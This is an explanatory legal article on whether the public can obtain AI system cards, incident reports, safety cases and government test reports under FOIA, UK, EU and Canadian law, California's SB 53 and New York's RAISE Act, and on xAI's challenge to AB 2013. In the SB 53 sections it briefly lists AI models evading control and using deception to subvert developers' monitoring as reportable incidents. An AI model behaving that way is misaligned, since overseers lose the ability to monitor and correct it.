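# Public disclosure of AI system cards and incident reports under access-to-information law

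## The documents, the bodies that hold them, and how access-to-information law works

Access-to-information laws give the public a right to obtain records that public bodies hold. The United States has had a federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) since 1966. Canada's Access to Information Act dates from the 1980s, the European Union applies Regulation 1049/2001 to its own institutions, and the United Kingdom has the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Under all four laws, a public body must release a requested record unless an exemption allows it to withhold all or part of it.

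Public bodies have recently begun to collect documents about artificial intelligence. Some come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Others come from carmakers, welfare software suppliers and officials who test AI systems themselves. Much of this material concerns public safety, and much of it came from companies that regard it as confidential. Four kinds of document matter most.

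A system card describes an AI model or system, its tests, its risks and its safeguards. A "model card" is a shorter form, which Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2019. OpenAI issued a system card with its GPT-4 model in March 2023, and the large developers now publish one with most major releases. The developer writes the card and puts it on its own website, so people can read it without making an access-to-information request. It is harder to get the material behind the card, which includes full test results, the prompts that testers used to probe for dangerous abilities, and any annex that the company gave only to a government.

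An incident report describes a harmful or dangerous event involving an AI system. The company that built or ran the system usually writes the report and sends it to a regulator, as a robotaxi operator does after a crash. Some legislatures have decided in advance whether the public can obtain these reports. California's SB 53, for example, exempts frontier developers' incident reports from the state's public records law.

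A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written safety cases for their regulators, and AI developers have adopted the format. The developer writes the case and may show it to a regulator, an outside reviewer or no one. Its claims, arguments and evidence can fall under different exemptions from disclosure.

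Officials themselves write the fourth kind of document, the government test report. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the US Department of Commerce, both test frontier models. Authorship matters because several commercial exemptions protect only information that a public body obtained from someone else.

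### Records in public hands

Access-to-information laws cover records that public bodies hold, not a company's own files. A member of the public cannot use FOIA to make OpenAI or Google hand over a document, however important it is. Disputes over AI documents therefore concern unpublished annexes that a company has given to officials, filings it has made to a regulator, and the government's own papers, such as test reports, emails, contracts and briefing notes.

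Each law defines the documents it covers differently. In the United States, the law covers a record only if an agency created or obtained it and controls it at the time of the request, and a requester cannot make the agency write a new record (McCraw and Townsend, 2023, *Hot Topics in Federal FOIA*). The EU regulation covers documents that an institution drew up or received and has in its possession, a definition the Court of Justice quoted in its 2007 judgment in *Kingdom of Sweden v. Commission of the European Communities and Others*. The UK's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* also covers information that another person holds on a public authority's behalf, which can include a contractor's files.

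FOIA covers only the federal executive. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Sheffner, 2020) lists Congress, the federal courts, state governments and most private recipients of federal grants as outside it. The grant cases go back to *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), in which the Supreme Court held that researchers' raw data from a federally funded diabetes study were not agency records. Officials had a right to obtain the data but had never exercised that right. By the same reasoning, if an official reads a safety case on a developer's screen and takes no copy, probably only the official's notes are agency records. An agreement that lets testers view documents but not download them can therefore limit public access even if neither side intended it to.

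The EU has a comparable gap. According to the European Ombudsman (2025), who investigates complaints against EU institutions, the Commission considers a document covered by the regulation only if staff have registered it.

### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a developer gives a US agency's testers an unpublished annex to a system card, and a reporter asks the agency for it. The steps below follow the text of FOIA in GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* and compare it with the other regimes.

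Anyone, of any nationality, may make the request, and it only needs to describe the records reasonably. In the EU, the right belongs to citizens, residents and organisations with a registered office in a member state, though many institutions accept requests from anyone.

The agency then searches for the record. It has 20 working days to decide whether to comply and can take 10 more in unusual circumstances, such as when it has to consult another agency. McCraw and Townsend note that agencies rarely meet these deadlines and that requesters often wait months. If an agency misses its deadline, the requester may go straight to court without an internal appeal. The UK limit is also 20 working days, with more time allowed for weighing the public interest. The EU limit is 15 working days, which an institution can extend by another 15. Sometimes a body will refuse to confirm that the record exists.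 It might be tempted to do so where confirming that a test exists would reveal an unreleased model.

If the annex looks commercially sensitive, the agency notifies the company and invites it to object. If the company does not object, the agency may release the annex. When the US Department of Labor received a request for federal contractors' workforce reports, it released the reports of every contractor that had not objected and at first withheld 16,755 reports from the 4,141 contractors that had objected. In the EU, an institution should consult the company if it is unclear whether an exemption applies, and the company may give its reasons but cannot veto release. In Britain, a code of practice under section 45 of the Act covers consultation.

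A company that loses the argument may sue to stop the release, which Americans call a "reverse-FOIA" suit. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that FOIA itself gives companies no right to block disclosure, so they rely on the general law for challenging agency decisions. An EU company can go to the General Court, which may order the institution to suspend its handling of the request while the case runs, and a company in Canada can apply to the Federal Court. British companies have the weakest formal position. Only the requester can complain to the regulator under the Act, so a supplier has to use other routes, such as a claim for breach of confidence.

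The next step is severance, in which officials black out the exempt parts of a record and release the rest. FOIA requires agencies to release "any reasonably segregable portion" of a record and to mark how much they deleted and under which exemption. For a long technical annex, this duty may largely determine what is released. An agency might have good grounds to delete the prompts that elicited dangerous chemistry information from a model, but much weaker grounds to delete the test date or the names of the risk categories.

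A US agency that refuses a request must explain why and say how the requester can challenge the decision. The requester has at least 90 days to appeal within the agency, and can then ask a federal district court to decide the matter afresh, with the burden of proof on the agency. The judge may read the withheld pages in private, but usually works from a Vaughn index, a list in which the agency describes each withheld record and the exemption it claims. In the EU, the requester has only 15 working days to ask for a review, called a confirmatory application. After a second refusal, the requester can complain to the Ombudsman for free within two years, or sue through a lawyer within two months. In Britain and Canada, the next step is to complain to an information commissioner.

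### Class, harm and the public interest

Exemptions differ in what a body has to prove, and this matters more than their subject. In *Exemptions*, the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), divides them into two types. A class-based exemption covers every record of a given type, whatever the effect of release. A prejudice-based exemption carries a harm test, so the body must show that release would cause, or would be likely to cause, a particular kind of damage.

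Exemptions also differ in what happens once they apply. If an exemption is absolute, the body can withhold the information without weighing the public interest, but if it is subject to a public interest test, the body must still release the information when the public interest in disclosure outweighs the public interest in withholding it. The ICO gives the example of two BBC contracts for collecting the television licence fee. The Commissioner accepted that release would probably prejudice the BBC's commercial interests, but still ruled for disclosure because the BBC had to account for public money and a consultation on the fee was under way.

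The table sets out the commercial, personal and intergovernmental exemptions on these lines.

| Provision | What it protects | Harm test | Public interest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| Exemption 4 | Trade secrets; confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person | None in the exemption; courts dispute how far the 2016 foreseeable-harm rule adds one | No |
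| Exemption 6 | Personnel, medical and similar files | Yes: a "clearly unwarranted" invasion of privacy | In effect: courts weigh privacy against what release would reveal about government |
| No single intergovernmental exemption | Agencies use Exemption 1 (classified), 3 (other statutes), 5 (internal deliberation) or 7(D) (confidential sources, including foreign agencies) | Varies; the foreseeable-harm rule does not reach Exemption 3 | No |
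| **United Kingdom** | | | |
| Section 41 | Information obtained from another person, where release would be an actionable breach of confidence | None in the section | Absolute, though the law of confidence has its own public interest defence |
| Section 43(1) | Trade secrets | No | Yes |
| Section 43(2) | Commercial interests of any person | Yes | Yes |
| Section 40(2) | Other people's personal data | No separate test; data protection law decides | Absolute where release would breach the data protection principles |
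| Section 27(1) | Relations with other states and international bodies; UK interests abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Section 27(2) | Confidential information from another state or international body | No | Yes |
| Section 28 | Relations between the UK's own administrations | Yes | Yes |
| **European Union** | | | |
| Article 4(2), first indent | Commercial interests, including intellectual property | Yes | Yes: an "overriding" interest |
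| Article 4(1)(b) | Privacy and personal data | Yes | No override clause; the requester must show a public-interest need for the data |
| Article 4(1)(a), third indent | International relations | Yes | No |
| **Canada** | | | |
| Section 20(1)(a) | Trade secrets of a third party | No | No |
| Section 20(1)(b) | Confidential financial, commercial, scientific or technical information that a third party supplied | No | Section 20(6), at the institution's discretion |
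| Section 20(1)(c) and (d) | Third party's finances, competitive position or negotiations | Yes | Section 20(6), at the institution's discretion |
| Section 19 | Personal information | No | None in the section; an institution may release where the Privacy Act permits, including on public interest grounds |
| Section 13 | Information obtained in confidence from other governments | No | No |
| Section 14 | Federal–provincial affairs | Yes | None stated; refusal is discretionary |

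For British readers, the important choice is between section 41, which the Act does not subject to a public interest test, and section 43, which it does. A developer that gives the government a document in confidence will prefer section 41. But section 41 applies only to information that the authority obtained from someone else, so an official's own findings about a model can be withheld only under section 43 or another exemption with that test. In its guidance, the ICO (2023) interprets section 43(2) as covering any legal person's commercial interests, including the authority's own.

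Privacy exemptions protect individuals rather than companies. In *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that a corporation has no "personal privacy" under another exemption that uses the same words, so a developer could hardly invoke Exemption 6 on its own behalf, though its engineers and the victims named in an incident report can. British data protection law does not cover the dead, so for a fatal accident the ICO points authorities towards the law of confidence, at least where the information came from a doctor or social worker.

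Canada gives the strongest protection to information from other governments. Under section 13, an institution must refuse to release it unless the government that supplied it agrees to its release or publishes it, according to a summary by the Government of Canada (2023). The EU is nearly as strict about international relations, since the first paragraph of Better Regulation's *Article 4 Exceptions* (2001) has no override clause. For a member state's own documents, however, the Court of Justice held in the Swedish case that the state cannot simply veto release and must base its objection on one of the regulation's exemptions.

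American agencies have to combine several legal protections to withhold records. One is the confidentiality statute, a separate law that removes a named kind of record from public access and applies under FOIA through Exemption 3. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) includes a defence statute on foreign governments' sensitive information and a provision that protects confidential commercial information arising from cooperative research agreements between federal laboratories and companies. A laboratory that tested an AI model under such an agreement could rely on that provision.

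Where a public interest test exists, its strength depends on who applies it and how. The Ombudsman's guide reports that a general appeal to transparency will not override an EU exemption, and that a requester normally needs a specific interest, such as the safety of a medicine. Wyatt's 2019 article, *The Anaemic Existence of the Overriding Public Interest in Disclosure*, criticises the EU courts' record in its title. Requesters have a better chance if they challenge the commercial claim itself. The Ombudsman does not normally regard a wish to hide defective products as a legitimate commercial interest, and the same reasoning would readily apply to a developer that wanted to hide a failed safety test. EU case-law also presumes that commercial information loses its sensitivity after five years, but that is a long time in AI, and a requester may have to argue that the information lost its sensitivity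 sooner.

### The American commercial test

Exemption 4 protects trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that someone outside the agency supplied and that is privileged or confidential. For 45 years, most of the argument was over the meaning of "confidential". Under *National Parks and Conservation Association v. Morton*, a 1974 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, information was confidential only if its release would probably either make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future or cause "substantial harm to the competitive position" of the supplier.

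The Supreme Court discarded that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps each year. The lower courts ordered release because the evidence of substantial competitive harm was too weak. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. Justice Gorsuch's majority opinion found no harm requirement in the wording of the exemption. It held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court left open whether information given without such an assurance would also qualify. Justice Breyer and two other justices disagreed on the harm requirement and would still have required genuine harm to the owner's business.

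A developer can easily meet the majority's standard. If it restricts an annex to a few employees and gives it to government testers under a confidentiality agreement, the annex is confidential, and the developer need not explain what a rival would do with it. But a company cannot claim to keep private what it has already published in its system card, and requesters can use that limit. Official explanations have lagged behind the change. The Department of Health and Human Services' *FOIA Exemptions & Exclusions*, last reviewed in February 2026, still describes Exemption 4 in terms of harm to a company's competitive posture or business interests.

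That description may be only partly right, because Congress added a foreseeable-harm rule in 2016. Under the rule, an agency may withhold information only if it "reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest protected by an exemption", or if another law prohibits disclosure. FOIA Wiki's *Foreseeable Harm Standard* traces the rule to a 2009 memorandum by Attorney General Eric Holder. The *Argus Leader* request was made before the amendment, so the Supreme Court did not consider the rule in that case. In 2021 the appeals court in Washington read the rule strictly in a case about the FBI's internal deliberations, requiring the agency to explain concretely how release "would", not merely "could", do damage.

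How the foreseeable-harm rule applies to Exemption 4 depends on which interest the exemption protects. In 2019 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, held that it protects confidentiality itself. On that view the rule adds nothing, since release always ends confidentiality. In *Seife v. Food and Drug Administration* (2022), a dispute over a drug company's clinical trial records, the federal appeals court in New York held that the exemption protects the supplier's commercial or financial interests. An agency must then foresee actual business harm, which restores much of the test that *Argus Leader* removed, though without the word "substantial". The FDA showed such harm and was allowed to withhold the records.

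The government can also argue that it does not have to foresee harm. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose certain business information without legal authority. If that statute covers everything within Exemption 4, then another law prohibits disclosure and the foreseeable-harm requirement does not apply. This argument matters a great deal for AI documents. An agency that has to foresee harm must say what a competitor would gain from, for example, a two-year-old list of a model's refusal failures, and for many passages of a safety document the answer might be very little.

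The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, could have settled both points in *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), but it did not need to because the dispute was over an earlier condition, the meaning of "commercial". A nonprofit newsroom had asked for the workforce reports that federal contractors filed between 2016 and 2020, which counted employees in ten job categories by sex and by race or ethnicity. The department selected a few objecting contractors as test cases, and five took part, including the security firm Allied Universal. It argued that because it sells hours of guarding, a count of its guards would disclose how much it can sell.

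The court ordered release. It held that information is commercial if it was made to be bought and sold or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit. Headcounts meet neither condition, since a rival would also need wages, schedules and overheads to work out a company's output or margins. The judges held that an indirect link to trade is not enough. They also rejected the district court's narrower reading, which required information to have commercial value. Under the court's test, neither a company's fear of bad publicity nor the information's lack of value affects whether it is commercial.

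The ruling helps developers withhold some records but not others. The court's examples of commercial information included documentation of products' health and safety experience, for which it cited a 1983 case about the Food and Drug Administration. Test results for a model on sale fit that description closely, and so do most incident reports about one. The number of people on a company's safety team looks much more like the workforce data that the court released, and arguably so does a description of who inside the company may halt a launch. Records about a model that the developer uses only internally are harder to classify, and the company would have to connect them to a current or planned product.

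### Canada: proof of harm and a safety override

Canadian law has kept separate tests for confidentiality and harm. As the table shows, section 20(1)(b) protects confidential technical information that a company supplied, whether or not release would cause harm, while section 20(1)(c) protects competitive position and requires the company to show a risk of harm. The Supreme Court of Canada explained the harm test in *Merck Frosst Canada Ltd. v. Canada (Health)* (2012), in which Merck tried to stop Health Canada from releasing parts of its application to market an asthma medicine. The Court ruled against Merck, holding that the company resisting release must show a reasonable expectation of probable harm. The company need not prove that harm is more likely than not, but it must show well more than a mere possibility. A developer with a general fear that rivals might learn something from its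 safety tests would probably also fail under paragraph (c), though it could still try paragraph (b).

Two further provisions in Justice Canada's *Access to Information Act* (1985) have no counterpart in FOIA. Under section 20(2), an institution cannot use the commercial exemption to withhold the results of product testing that a government body carried out or commissioned, unless the testing was done for a fee as a service to an outside client. The institution must also give the requester a written explanation of the test methods. The wording leaves open whether an evaluation of an AI model counts as "product testing", but it fits a finished model on the market better than a prototype.

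The other provision, section 20(6), is an override that lets an institution release a company's confidential information if doing so would serve the public interest in health, public safety or environmental protection and that interest clearly outweighs the company's loss. An American official who found an alarming passage in a developer's safety case would have no such clause to apply, and would have to consider whether releasing it violated the Trade Secrets Act.

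The Canadian power is discretionary, and it does not extend to trade secrets. Under the fairly narrow definition in *Merck Frosst*, a trade secret must be secret, its owner must have meant to keep it so, it must have an industrial or commercial use, and the owner must have an interest in it that deserves legal protection. A developer's training methods could well meet all four conditions. A finding that its model helps users to make a toxin would be less likely to meet the last two.

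## California and New York: published system cards and confidential incident reports

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish some safety documents, including a report on each new model. Developers send others, including reports of dangerous incidents, to a state agency in confidence, and the act exempts these documents from the California Public Records Act, the state's access-to-information law.

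The law covers only very large models. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's database of AI legislation, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained such a model, or begun to, is a frontier developer. Most of the heavier duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

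### What developers publish

A large frontier developer must post a safety framework on its website and follow it. The framework describes how the company decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

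All of this concerns "catastrophic risk", which the act defines narrowly as the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore comply with SB 53 without publishing anything about bias, privacy or bad medical advice.

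The second published document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information satisfies the duty, so companies that already published system cards can keep the same format.

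The act requires only summaries, however, so a company can withhold the full test results, the prompts and the outside evaluators' own reports. The duty to publish applies only when a company deploys a model, which the act defines as making it available to a third party for use. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation does not count. A company that uses a powerful model only internally does not have to publish a transparency report on it, though a large developer must send the state a summary of any risk assessment, normally every three months.

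SB 53 also makes published statements more reliable as evidence. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which apply only to large developers and can reach $1 million per violation.

A developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

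This explanation serves part of the purpose of a Vaughn index. But the company decides on its own redactions, and the act gives readers no procedure for contesting them. Readers also cannot request the full text under the Public Records Act, because the company holds it and the state does not. The Attorney General could presumably demand it in an investigation or a lawsuit, which seems to be the main use of the five-year rule. After five years the company may destroy the text.

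Of the permitted grounds, trade secrecy may be the hardest to apply broadly. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains that California law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner has taken steps to keep secret. That is narrower than the federal commercial exemption, which does not depend on the information's value. A table showing that a model often failed to refuse dangerous requests would be embarrassing, but a rival could do little with it. Public safety is a more flexible ground. It plainly covers the prompts that produced the dangerous answers, and a cautious company might also apply it to the failure rates. A federal contract could also limit publication, because SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body.

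### The incident report, from filing to annual summary

Section 22757.13(a) of California's Business and Professions Code requires the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". Cal OES has created an online portal for these reports, which its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential for both developers and the public.

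A report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The section does not require a developer to explain the cause, estimate the harm or say what it has done to prevent a repeat, though the office could ask for more. Some reports may therefore be very short, and a requester who obtained one might learn less from it than from a system card.

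The definition of a critical safety incident is also demanding. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

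Under California's SB 53, a developer might have nothing to report if thieves copied a model's weights without anyone being hurt. The July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face fell outside the law, and legislators have since looked at amending it. The law's whistleblower provisions use a slightly wider definition, which also covers weight theft that causes loss of property. A safety employee could therefore be protected when telling the Attorney General about an event that the employer had no duty to report.

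Subdivision (b) requires the office to provide a confidential way to submit the summaries of internal-use risk and to restrict access to staff with "a specific need to know".

Under subdivision (c), a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must inform an appropriate authority, such as a police force or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. A developer that learns more later may amend its first report. Under subdivision (d), the office must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

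Under subdivision (e), the office or the Attorney General may pass reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", but they must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security. The list omits foreign governments and other developers, who might have the most immediate use for a warning about a flaw shared by several models.

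Under subdivision (f), the Public Records Act does not apply to incident reports submitted to the office, reports on internal-use risk, or reports that employees make under the whistleblower provisions. The exemption covers the whole document. The office does not have to show that release would cause harm, and a requester cannot argue that the public interest outweighs secrecy or ask for the harmless parts. Without subdivision (f), the office could withhold a report under the Act's general balancing exemption only by showing that the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure, and it would normally have to release any part that it could reasonably separate from the exempt part.

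California's constitution requires the legislature to justify a new limit on public access with findings about the interest the limit protects. The legislature did this in the last section of SB 53, finding that the three kinds of report may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". It did not cite trade secrets or competition there, although other parts of the act protect trade secrets by name.

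That reasoning is convincing for an attack still in progress, or for a description of how someone obtained weapons instructions from a model, but much less so for the date of an incident that ended two years ago. Yet the exemption has no time limit. A challenge on this ground would probably fail, since the constitution requires findings and the legislature made them. But the constitution also requires courts to read limits on access narrowly, which could matter for records that subdivision (f) does not clearly cover.

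The exemption covers a report "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", so it does not cover a 24-hour warning sent only to the police. To withhold the warning, the police would have to rely on the Public Records Act's other exemptions, such as the one for investigative files, which might well be enough. The office's own emails and analyses are not "reports" in this sense, though they may quote one. Subdivision (f) also does not prevent a developer, or a member of the public who filed a report, from publishing it.

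A California exemption does not govern how a federal agency responds to a FOIA request for an incident report it received from the state. FOIA's Exemption 3 applies only to confidentiality statutes passed by Congress, so the agency would need another ground for withholding the report. The most obvious is Exemption 4, though the agency might then have to foresee harm from release. A report that nobody can obtain from California might therefore be partly available from the federal agency, although the agency could also classify it or treat it as a law enforcement record.

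From 1 January 2027, subdivision (g) requires the office to send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Subdivision (f) does not exempt this report, so a member of the public should be able to obtain it. The report may contain little detail, however, because the office must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must also keep the incidents anonymous, and few companies train models of this size. If the office has reviewed only one or two incidents in a year, almost any useful detail could identify the company.

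Under the remaining subdivisions of section 22757.13, as reproduced on the legal research site Counsel Stack, the office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then declare that it will comply with the federal rules instead, even if they do not require any report to California. Access to its reports would then depend on FOIA and any secrecy clause Congress had written, and the state's annual summary would cover fewer incidents.

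### SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given the state fuller documents but withheld them from the public. According to a summary on the legislative tracking site Legiplex, the bill would have required an outside auditor to report on each developer's compliance. The developer would have had to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show it to the Attorney General on request. The bill exempted both the audit report and the developer's safety protocol from the Public Records Act.

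Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 gives requesters access to the unredacted text. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General routinely compare the published version with the original, whereas SB 53 has no such clause and no compulsory audit. The two also differ in the longer term, because a later legislature could repeal an exemption and open records the state already holds, but it could not release documents the state never collected.

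New York's RAISE Act, which was amended in March 2026 and takes effect in January 2027, follows the California model. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes its requirements as similar to SB 53's. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. They report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers and has long experience with confidential filings. The act exempts the reports from the state's Freedom of Information Law. The office will publish its first annual report in 2028.

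The shorter deadline should help officials respond, but it gives the public no more information while the reports stay exempt. It may also make the reports less detailed, because a company will often know little about the cause of an incident after three days.

New York's ordinary rule on business records is more favourable to requesters. Under the Freedom of Information Law, an agency can withhold information obtained from a company if disclosure would cause "substantial injury" to the company's competitive position, a test much like the federal one before *Argus Leader*. Under the RAISE Act's exemption, developers do not have to meet this test for their incident reports.

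Assembly Bill 1410, introduced in New York's legislature, would require companies to renew any claim of secrecy for records they gave to state agencies every three years. This would suit AI documents, since a test result that is sensitive at a model's launch may be useless to rivals three years later. It would also shift the burden to companies, which would let a claim lapse once they lost interest in keeping the secret. But the bill deals with claims that companies make, whereas the RAISE Act protects incident reports whether or not the company asks for it. Incident reports would therefore probably stay secret even under the renewal rule.

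### xAI's case against compelled publication

Developers' strongest legal objection to compelled publication comes from a lawsuit over another California law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. The law requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to the public in California to post a "high-level summary" of its training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they include copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected them. The law applies to systems released since January 2022. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) notes that, unlike SB 53, it makes no exception for trade secrets.

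Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a general disclosure that it said revealed no trade secrets. It argued that full compliance would require much more.

The first claim relies on the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to take private property without compensation. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can be property of this kind. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI argued that developers compete by finding good data that their rivals are not using, and that publishing the sources would give rivals a "roadmap". It also said that consumers would gain little, because they care about how a model performs and have no use for technical details of its training.

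xAI put this claim in two forms. One was that the law takes the secret outright, as if the state had seized a piece of land. Hattingh knows of no case in which that argument has succeeded for a trade secret. The other was that the regulation interferes with the secret so heavily that it amounts to a taking. Here courts weigh the owner's economic loss, the purpose of the government's action, and whether the owner could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it developed it. The law's reach back to 2022 helps xAI on the last point, since the company cannot now withdraw from a market it entered before the rule existed. On the other side, Hattingh argues that no tradition protects high-level summaries of AI training data, and that a company investing in so new an industry should have expected regulation. He also doubts that a summary gives much away. A developer can reveal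 that it filters its data and keep the filtering method to itself.

The second claim concerns speech. A law that makes a company publish something compels it to speak, and Sokhansanj and Arnold describe three tests that American courts apply to such laws. Strict scrutiny requires the law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest, and few laws survive it. If the speech is commercial, courts may apply the intermediate *Central Hudson* test, which requires the law to directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test, *Zauderer*, allows the state to require factual and uncontroversial statements if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest and are not unduly burdensome. xAI argued for strict scrutiny. It also claimed that the law was too vague because it does not define "dataset" or specify how much detail a summary needs.

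On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal district court for central California, refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that xAI had standing to sue because it faced a credible risk of enforcement, but found that it had not shown it was likely to win on any claim.

PPC Land reports that the judge found xAI's trade-secret argument too abstract. xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive, and its complaint conceded that many AI companies' datasets overlap. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". He left open the possibility that datasets could be trade secrets if a company described them more specifically. Developers will face the same difficulty whenever a law requires them to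 identify a trade secret, including when they have to defend a redaction under SB 53. It is hard to prove that a fact is valuable to rivals without revealing something about it, though courts can receive such evidence in private.

*California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces much of the reasoning on speech. Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between products. For example, a consumer might want to know whether a model had trained on medical data before relying on it for medical questions. Bernal rejected xAI's argument that the law tried to influence what models say. The remark about bias that xAI relied on came from a trade union federation that supported the bill, and the statute does not mention bias.

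Bernal then chose the intermediate test, though he suggested that the summaries might have met the lenient one. He thought it too early to decide whether the law demanded more than it needed to, but wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning on this point. California could therefore still lose on it if xAI offers better evidence that the summaries are of little use to consumers. Bernal was less receptive to the vagueness claim, observing that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty.

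xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), the company argued that the only interest California had offered was "consumer curiosity", which the judge himself had called generally insufficient. It said he had saved the law by speculating that the state might later find a better reason.

California replies that the summaries are factual product disclosures that let people compare systems and judge their likely biases and limits. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the state also says the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has yet to identify a specific secret it would have to publish. xAI answers that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. In Legal Advocates for Safe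 Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a nonprofit and 28 scholars and civil society groups support the state's case for a lenient test and compare the summary to an ingredient label. OpenAI and Anthropic also weakened xAI's position by posting their summaries without suing, as Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*. Their summaries are fairly general, however, and California has not yet indicated whether they are detailed enough.

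A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Atkins (2026) reported in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's position and cited their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. Judge Danielle Forrest also asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November. AB 2013 remains in force, and the district court has paused its own proceedings. The appeal will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief, but the legal test the Ninth Circuit chooses would guide courts in later cases about other laws.

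SB 53 is more likely than AB 2013 to survive a trade-secret claim because developers can redact their secrets. Sokhansanj calls the redaction right a "safety valve" but concedes that it may undercut the law's transparency. A free-speech claim is a greater threat to SB 53 than to AB 2013. A list of data sources is factual, whereas a summary of catastrophic-risk assessments contains the company's judgments about a contested subject. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online businesses report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because it required them to give opinions. SB 53's disclosures are also less closely tied to consumers, since the people at risk from an AI-assisted weapon are mostly not the model's customers. In SB 53's favour, the law mainly requires developers to publish their own frameworks and report results under them. The same court suggested,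 in a case about social media companies' moderation reports, that a state may require companies to disclose their existing policies.

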